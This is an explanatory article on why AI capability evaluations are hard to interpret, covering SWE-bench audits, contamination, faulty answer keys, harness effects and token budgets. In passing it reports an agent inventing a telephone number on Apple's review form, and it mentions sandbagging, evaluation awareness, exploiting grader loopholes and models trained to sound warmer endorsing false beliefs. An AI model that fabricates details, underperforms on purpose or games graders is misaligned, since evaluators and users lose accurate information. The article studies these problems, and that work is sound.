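# The limits of AI capability evaluations: why abilities are hard to measure and uneven progress is hard to forecast

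## What a capability evaluation measures and how one is run

A capability evaluation gives an AI system tasks to estimate what it can do. Most of the systems evaluated are language models, which learn from large collections of text and code and produce text in reply to a prompt. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. Each task or question in a benchmark is called an item. The grader, which determines whether an answer counts as correct, can be an answer key, a set of automatic tests, a second model or a person.

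An evaluator sees only what a model does in a particular test, but people usually want to know what it can do under good conditions (its capability) or what it tends to do in use (its propensity). In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent, a language model with software that lets it act over many steps, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The app went live, so the capability exists, but the experimenters had to step in when the agent lost track of login details they had given it. The agent asked for help with those details, yet it invented a telephone number when Apple's review form asked for one. One run cannot establish a propensity, but the invented number reflects behaviour rather than skill, and recording only a pass would have hidden it. The *International AI Safety Report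 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, judges current methods unreliable for measuring both capabilities and propensities.

### One coding item from start to finish

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a coding benchmark, from work that programmers had already done. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, users file "issues" (bug reports or requests) and developers answer them with "pull requests" (proposed changes to the code). The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 items. A year later, OpenAI and the original team released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 items that professional developers had screened.

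OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows one of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The bug report, a few lines long, describes a user passing the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" to a function called kernS, which should turn it into a mathematical expression. The program stops with an error because it reads a variable before that variable has a value. The model receives this report and a copy of SymPy from before the repair, but does not see the tests.

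A model on its own only produces text, so evaluators run it inside a harness, which many researchers call a "scaffold". This is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it through the task. The model writes a command, the harness executes it and returns the output, and the model writes the next one. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a common harness with a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, an editing tool that checks the code for errors, and a search command. The choice of harness can shift scores considerably, so SWE-bench has a separate comparison of language models beside its main leaderboard, which ranks whole systems.

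The model submits a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. Grading software applies the patch to the old copy of SymPy, adds the human developer's tests, and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human repair and passed after it; here they include a check that kernS returns 2*x/(x-1) for the text in the bug report. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the repair, and they catch damage to other parts of the library. The patch must pass every test in both sets. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) states that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else, and a missing or invalid patch count equally as failures.

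The score is the percentage of items that the model resolves. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full set (45 of 2,294 items). In August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the Verified set (166 of 500). Both figures are long out of date, but evaluators still compute the score the same way.

### The main formats

Multiple choice is the easiest format to grade. GPQA, a science benchmark, has 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. A model can get such questions right by elimination or luck, and few jobs consist of picking from a list of options. Short-answer benchmarks remove the options. GSM8K, for example, sets grade-school math word problems, and the grader checks that the final answer matches the key exactly. SWE-bench is an agentic task, in which the model acts through tools and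 the grader checks the final state of the code rather than an answer.

Some tasks have no answer key. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the answers are written proofs that a competent person has to read and mark. Expert grading of this kind is slow, so people look for substitutes. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of long professional tasks, was designed for expert reviewers. As Kapoor and colleagues note, its results commonly circulate in a version graded by a language model, which is a different measurement of the same tasks.

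An uplift study measures people's performance rather than the model's, by comparing a group that works with the AI system to a group that works without it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks. The programmers believed the tools were speeding them up, so a survey of them would have produced the opposite finding.

Trials that resemble real work cost more, so evaluators can afford fewer of them. The App Store experiment cost about $1,000 for one app, mostly for checking Apple's review queue, and a single run gives little evidence of how often the agent would succeed. Multiple-choice questions provide hundreds of data points for very little money, but answering them is less like the work people need done.

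### Construct validity

A model's "mathematical reasoning" cannot be measured directly, as a person's height can. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl set out the idea in 1955 in their work on psychological testing.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark into four parts: the phenomenon of interest, the task used to represent it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim based on the score. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is exact match. They consider the benchmark a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. They are warier of using it to support claims about "logical reasoning", since the problems also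 require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Their other mathematical example is AIME, a competition that bans calculators and uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A good score there would therefore not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

*How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* (Reuel, 2025) makes the same complaint about GPQA. Anthropic had reported a score of 87% on it under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. One reader might conclude from this that the model can write a research paper, another that it can help with high-school homework. Reuel doubts that 448 multiple-choice questions in three sciences support even the developer's label, because a model may answer them without reasoning. That seems right as a criticism of the label, but the score still measures how well a model answers hard science questions.

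Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 and had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, and 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are uncertain because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, and the search missed benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences. Small errors in the percentages would not change the broad finding that almost every paper had a weakness somewhere between the phenomenon it set out to measure and the claim it made.

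*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two ways to check validity empirically. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, models that score higher on one should tend to score higher on the others (convergent validity). Scores on these tests should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity).

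A score on SWE-bench Verified supports a fairly narrow claim about what a model can do. Brand and Denain report that 87% of the benchmark's items are bug fixes, that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django, and that annotators expected an experienced engineer to need less than an hour for about 90% of the items. On their reading, a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium problems in Python projects on its own, but it would not show that the model can design a system or work in a company's private code.

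### Why a success proves more than a failure

One genuine example is enough to show that a model can do something, but an evaluator trying to show that it cannot would have to rule out every prompt, tool, budget and training method that might have brought the ability out.

Two failures on SWE-bench illustrate the difference, though both count as zero in the score. In an item from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, the model found the right function but rewrote it to behave as though a certain setting were always on. Its failure on a test with the setting off showed that it had misread the code. In an item from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the bug report describes a function that ignores one of its options. The hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the model never sees, so even an excellent engineer would fail.

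Obstacles outside the test can do the same. Kapoor and colleagues had to intervene five times in the App Store run, but four of the interventions dealt with Apple's rules or a crash in the harness. An automatic benchmark with no human to step in might have recorded a failure at the first of these four.

Chance also affects the results. A model that succeeds on one attempt in twenty will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). Bean and colleagues cite an experiment by Phuong and colleagues in which repeated trials revealed tasks that a model could do but usually failed.

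A correct result doesn't always show that a model has the ability being tested. The model may have guessed or memorised a multiple-choice answer, and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) documents patches that pass the official tests but fail other tests from the same project. Even a genuine success shows only that the model can do the task. That is enough reason to take a dangerous skill seriously, but someone who wants a dependable coding assistant also needs to know how often it fails.

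### The steps from ability to claim

Evaluators first choose the test items. Some items are faulty, and some may already be in the model's training data with their answers (contamination). Evaluators then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training (elicitation). Finally, a grader scores the model's output. The model's own behaviour can make this score inaccurate. It may exploit a loophole in the grader, recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) or deliberately underperform (sandbagging).

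Once answers are graded, evaluators compare models' scores. Small differences may be noise, and when the leading models all score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them. Evaluators also combine many results into one number. METR, a non-profit research organisation, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes skilled humans. The research institute Epoch AI uses many benchmarks to estimate a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single number can hide uneven or "jagged" abilities, where a model is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find similar or easier.

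The remaining steps draw conclusions that go beyond the tests. Evaluators first infer how well a model would perform in real work, often by comparing it with a human baseline, which is the measured results or working time of people on the same tasks. Developers then decide whether the model has a dangerous capability by comparing its results with a capability threshold, a level at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. The last step is to forecast what later models will do. Errors in any step carry over into the steps after it.

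### Who runs evaluations, and what rests on them

Developers test their own models and commonly publish the results in a "system card" at release. OpenAI had a practical reason to repair SWE-bench, which it used as one measure of model autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking severe risks. Outside groups check and extend this work. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports the institute's own runs on 484 of the 500 items. These runs used Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also evaluates models. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Princeton HAL, an academic group, covers agents on the same benchmark. Outsiders are at a disadvantage because leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they have released.

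Reuel points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators of whether a model poses systemic risk. Developers of models found to pose such risk have heavier obligations. Bengio and colleagues report that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they could.

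Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" to mean that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They attribute it to benchmarks that miss the ability they are meant to measure, conditions of use that differ from the test, and failures that no one thought to test for. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

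The evidence in their review stops in December 2025, and its description of what models can do is now more out of date than its description of the tests. They find that tests overstate a system's usefulness more often than they understate it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that scores can be either too high or too low, because developers can train for any task defined precisely enough to benchmark, while small budgets and incidental obstacles hold scores down. If they are right, applying a fixed discount to benchmark scores won't forecast real performance.

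## Faulty test items and answers seen in training

Faulty test items and contamination can both distort benchmark scores. An item is faulty if its answer key is wrong, its question is ambiguous, or its tests reject correct solutions. Faulty items usually lower scores because models get no credit for correct work. Contamination, where test answers appear in the training data, raises scores because the model may already know them. SWE-bench Verified has both problems, which makes its top scores hard to interpret.

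### Tests that reject correct code

Three engineers independently reviewed each of the 1,699 items screened for SWE-bench Verified, but some faulty items remained. By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the items explained the slowdown, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 items that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these items had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

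The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited items, was that tests depended on unstated details, like the exact warning in the scikit-learn item. In an item from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation from the developers' own fix, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8% of the items, the tests cover more than the description does. A SymPy item describes one bug in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the developers had fixed three bugs at once and tested for all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

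### Why scores should stall near 84%

59.4% of 138 is about 82 items, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass those 82 without having seen the answers, a model that solved everything else would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%.

This ceiling is only approximate. OpenAI's reviewers counted both extremely difficult and impossible items as faulty, and a model might well guess a name as natural as get_annotation, which would raise the ceiling. The reviewers may also have misjudged some items, in either direction. The other 362 items matter less here because o3 solved them consistently, so their tests accept at least one solution that a model can find. OpenAI reviewed items that models failed, where faults are more common, so 59.4% is not the fault rate of the whole benchmark.

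A score of 90% would mean 450 passes, at least 32 of them on items that the reviewers judged faulty. Guesswork could explain a few of those passes, but memory would more likely explain most of them. OpenAI already had evidence of memorized answers at scores below the ceiling, because its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that looked almost impossible. In one Django item, the hidden tests require an edit_only parameter that the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the fact that Django added this parameter around version 4.1. An experienced Django developer might know that too, but the item is meant to test whether a model can work out a fix from code written before the parameter existed.

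A score below 84% can therefore hide both defects. Suppose a model solves 90% of the 418 sound items without having seen their answers, and none of the faulty ones. It scores 75%, well below its ability. If it has also memorized the answers to 31 faulty items, it scores 81%. A model that had seen no answers would have to solve 97% of the sound items to reach the same score.

### The replacement had the same trouble

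In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks, but it retracted the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment, labelling 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five per task, labelled 249 broken (34.1%). The tasks that the filter didn't flag were not reviewed as closely, so the true number may be higher.

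Many of the faults were familiar, and OpenAI attributes them to how such benchmarks are made. Developers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and have no reason to make them fair to an outsider who solves the problem differently. But some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, which raises scores. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose them in 4.1%.

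The best score on the 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 passes. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the passes came from broken tasks. Weak tests could account for about 69 of these. The other 36 or more were on tasks whose tests or instructions should have made a model fail unless it had seen the answer. Either models can infer unstated requirements better than the reviewers assumed, or they have memorized some of the answers. OpenAI had also found contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though the cases were rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified.

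### Wrong answer keys in science and mathematics

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions by subject experts, meant to stay difficult after models had passed 90% on older tests. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and outside experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, a data company that helped build the exam, later found an error rate of 18% in its own check. The figures differ partly because experts disagree about what counts as an error, and little can be learned from either about the mathematics or humanities questions.

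The way the exam's makers chose questions helps explain the errors. They kept a question only if the leading models of the time got it wrong, and a good model is almost always marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and that models answer 80% of the sound ones correctly. The models miss 190 of the 950 sound questions and are marked wrong on nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The benchmark keeps about 240 questions, of which about 21% are faulty, four times the original rate. Careful review could have removed the faulty questions, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully.

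FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can take a specialist hours or days, had many faulty problems despite the greater time and expertise behind it. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The count rose after a human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. Tier 4, the hardest part, had 19 faulty problems out of 50. If all 19 had wrong official answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on that tier.

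Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the corrected version while the ranking of models stayed similar, as would be expected if the errors had lowered every model's score by about the same number of points. The old scores were therefore still reasonable for comparing models, but they considerably overstated how much research-level mathematics was out of reach.

AI systems helped find the errors in all three of these recent audits (SWE-bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath), which would have cost far more without them. But they may also bias which errors are found. A reviewing model is most likely to notice a wrong answer key when its own answer differs, so it can miss a key that contains a mistake it would also make. Human review catches some of these cases if people also check items that no model flagged.

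### How answers reach the training data

Developers train language models on public text and code, and many benchmarks are built from the same sources. The fixes used in SWE-bench and the release notes describing them are on GitHub, so a model could have learned the answers even if the benchmark had never existed. Once evaluators publish a dataset, copies and discussions of it also spread. OpenAI recommends that evaluators put datasets behind passwords and add canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that developers can search for to filter the files out of their training data. Canary strings only work if every copy keeps them and every developer filters for them.

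A benchmark that is never posted online can still leak through testing, because the evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. A developer may also have legitimate access to the questions. For example, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, as Epoch AI discloses, has exclusive access to a subset of its problems.

### How evaluators detect contamination

The most direct way to check whether a model saw test items in training is to ask it to recite them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each SWE-bench Verified item. GPT-5 was given the answers and had 15 turns to try different prompts. A judge model rated how much new detail the responses contained, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced the fix or exact wording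 from the description for at least some items. Given only an item's identification number, Gemini produced the text of the bug report and the corrected line of code. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the original file word for word.

This is strong evidence of exposure, since nobody could work out a stranger's comment by reasoning, but it does not show how much the exposure raised scores. A model that can recite a fix might have solved the item anyway. Exposure may also have taught a model which function to change, even if it cannot recite the fix. Developers can train models not to quote their training data, which would hide the evidence without removing the advantage. OpenAI tested models without extended reasoning, so the results do not apply directly to the highest-scoring systems.

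A second method is to write a new test that matches the old one and compare the scores. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI published GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new grade-school mathematics problems similar in style and difficulty to those in GSM8K. Some families of models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to show larger drops. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, so their GSM8K scores were roughly right even though the items had been online for years. Exposure to test items is therefore not proof that a score is inflated.

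The comparison's reliability depends on how closely the two tests match. Slightly harder new problems make an uncontaminated model look contaminated, while slightly easier ones hide contamination. A parallel test also misses broader preparation. If a developer trains a model on thousands of GSM8K-style problems, the model's scores will rise on both tests and the gap between them will stay small.

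Rewording existing items takes less work than writing new ones. An evaluator changes the names and numbers in a word problem, or describes a bug in different words, and checks whether the score falls. A model that memorised "the answer is 18" will fail when the answer becomes 23, but one that learned the method from a leaked solution will still pass. New numbers can also lower the score of a model that memorised nothing, because they can make the arithmetic harder, especially in AIME problems, which are designed to keep it easy. A reworded bug report still comes with the same project files, which may be enough for a model to recognise the item.

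None of these methods can prove that a model is clean, so evaluators have put more effort into tests whose answers were never available.

### Private and newly written tests

Epoch AI keeps all but 12 of the FrontierMath problems private and computes its headline scores on the private ones. This prevents ordinary leaks, although it doesn't stop a test from becoming too easy as models improve. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors. They found the ones in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions, and anyone who doubts OpenAI's findings about SWE-bench can check the items, but very few people could have noticed a wrong answer key in FrontierMath. Outsiders also have to trust the arrangements between Epoch AI and the company that paid for the problems.

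First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, uses problems that came up in its contributors' own research and that they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released the first ten in February 2026, with the answers encrypted for about a week. The team had tried out candidate questions on commercial models with data sharing switched off, but Google still kept such conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. A typical mathematician comes up with only a few suitable questions a year, and each can be used only once, because publishing a problem spoils it for later tests.

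Participants tested their own systems on the first batch. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems it had used human judgment to pick the best of a few attempts, and that its process was not a properly controlled evaluation. For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes precautions against both defects. A human expert refereed each contributor's own solution, which guards against wrong answer keys. Contributors could consult AI systems about their problems only under agreements that no data would be kept. The organisers dropped two problems after preliminary tests under those terms, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and the other because a search found a reference that nearly settled it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the strongest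 model in the later test, could not be used in the preliminary tests because OpenAI did not offer it on those terms.

About 30 mathematicians graded 39 solutions from four systems without knowing which system had written each one. At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. Nature called this exercise the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

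Even so, one of the ten problems shows how hard it is to keep a test free of published answers. Richard Schwartz of Brown University adapted it from his 2025 proof about the shortest strip of paper that can form a Möbius band, and reworded it so that no system could just quote his theorem. Three of the four systems solved it, all by translating his published proof into the new setting. Some reused his terminology and labels without crediting him for them. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof would solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might spend years on it. The success is evidence that the systems can recognise and adapt a relevant proof, as mathematicians often do, but it is little evidence of whether they could have found the central idea.

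This kind of testing is expensive. Running the four systems cost between $117 and $4,799 each, and some wrong answers cost almost $1,000 to produce. The organisers also had to recruit contributors and pay referees. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, calling the grading of AI proofs "kind of a painful, thankless task". Despite the expense, the test had only ten problems, so each was worth ten percentage points.

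The organisers repeated the exercise with ten new problems in October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved nine and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own for $36. The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness that combines several companies' models. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none. Because the problems were new, leaked answers are unlikely to explain such a large gap. ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra each solved two more problems than in June, but this improvement is harder to interpret because the problems had changed.

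Mathematical research is a cheaper source of new problems. Abouzaid and colleagues describe RealMath, a benchmark that collects questions from papers posted after a model's training data ends. It can be refreshed automatically, but it has to favour results with a short answer that software can check, and a result may have circulated in talks or drafts before its paper appeared. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on a random sample of conjectures that mathematicians have posed but not yet settled. If a conjecture really is open, no answer can have leaked, but someone has to check each claimed proof without an answer key. A model's failure may also only mean that the problem is too hard for everyone.

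## Elicitation: how tools, budgets and training change what a model shows

One model can get very different scores on the same benchmark, even if the items are sound and no answers have leaked, because the result also depends on how the evaluator runs the model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompt and settings the tester used. It possesses the capability if it would do the task well with some reasonable prompt. A prompt that supplies the skill itself doesn't count as reasonable, so a tester can ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but can't paste a French-English dictionary into the prompt. Evaluators use elicitation to get a model to exhibit the capabilities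 it possesses.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares the gains from different techniques on one scale. A technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve a model's score as much as the technique does. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The compute-equivalent gain from the tools was therefore more than 20 on those tests.

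Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues took these numbers from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single one. The gains also tend to be narrow. For example, a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic. But the survey showed early on that a model's abilities when its training ends are a poor guide to what people will soon get it to do.

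### Prompts

The easiest way to change a score is to change the text the model receives. Adding a few solved examples was worth a factor of more than 26 on one language benchmark, though less on others. Encouraging a model to work "step by step" was worth a factor of more than 9 on many benchmarks, but each answer cost about ten times as much because the model wrote more. OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they answer, so this instruction matters less than it did.

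Wording can still matter in ways a tester wouldn't expect. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A prompt can also leave out useful information. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, the score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people, but models are not told this.

### Tools and the harness

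ARC-AGI-3 also provides the clearest recent example of how much a harness can affect a model's score. Its games come without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and goal by acting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigates why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on these games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part of it too.

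OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaces old material with a summary when the record gets long. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and produces).

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on a set of games that are not public:

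| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best Provider Adapter run scored higher than the best Standard run and cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. Reasoning effort made a large difference on the Standard harness and almost none on the Provider Adapter. Oddly, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because with reasoning off it wrote more of its working in the visible notes, which that harness keeps.

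Neither harness gives the model any information about the games. The Provider Adapter only stops the test from discarding the model's own work, so it is a reasonable way to elicit the ability by the standard of Greenblatt and colleagues. That makes 99.9% the better estimate of what Astra can do in these games. For comparisons with other companies' models, 62.7% is better, because those models ran under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had itself published, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

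ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That is a good reason not to compare the results with the human scores. But someone deciding whether to use Astra for programming would want the tools included, since Astra would have them in practice.

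### Thinking time and token budgets

Evaluators usually stop a run after a set number of tokens, turns or hours. Until recently the limit rarely mattered, because models got stuck early and extra time only added cost. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company, found that this had changed by November 2025 for cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

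The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million, a gain of between five and six points per doubling. The next five or six points would require 100 million tokens. An average run at AISI's 50-million limit cost about $10, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each.

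A low token limit cuts off attempts at long tasks but leaves enough for short ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task they could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. An earlier AISI analysis put the longest task in this suite at 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably extrapolated from the fitted curve.

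The token limit also affects how fast models seem to improve, because newer models gain more from large budgets. For models released over the past year, AISI estimates a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Even 50 million may be too few, since Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving on simulated attacks against whole networks when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million.

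Larger budgets help much less on some other tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with larger token budgets than usual. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of about 12 points on FrontierMath, and going from 64,000 to 5 million added about 12 on Humanity's Last Exam. Both averages have wide margins of error, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so each problem is worth more than eight points. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, gained 0.3 points when the budget rose from 16,000 to 10 million tokens. SWE-bench Pro also gained 0.3, but its usual budget was already 16 million tokens.

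A flat curve doesn't always mean that a model has reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a different harness might have produced larger gains. Faulty tasks could also flatten a curve. The six models averaged 67% on a sample of SWE-bench Pro, about the same as the share of the benchmark's tasks that OpenAI's reviews judged sound (66% to 73%). This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to check the tasks before concluding that more thinking time doesn't help.

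Extra time can even make an answer worse. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a poorer one. McFadyen and colleagues' curves don't show this because they score each run by its best submission. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, since 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

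The formula applies to a single task, not to an average over a benchmark. Suppose a model always solves 5 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 95. Its average success rate is 5%, but after 50 tries at each task it will still have solved only 5. An evaluator has to run each task several times to find out whether the successes are spread across many tasks or concentrated in a few.

The 92% fairly counts as ability if someone without the answer key can recognise the successful attempt. For example, a programmer can run tests on each version of a program, a proof checker can reject faulty proofs, and an intruder can tell whether a password worked. Repeated attempts also cost money, which AISI and Irregular measure as cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a try and a 5% success rate, each success costs about $200.

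The formula can make guessing look like ability if there is no way to recognise which attempts succeeded. Someone who picks at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Counting only the best attempt is also misleading when failures do harm, for example when an agent deletes the wrong files in most of its runs. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between measuring average performance, which needs a large sample, and measuring what an agent can achieve at its best, which needs enough resources to get past incidental failures.

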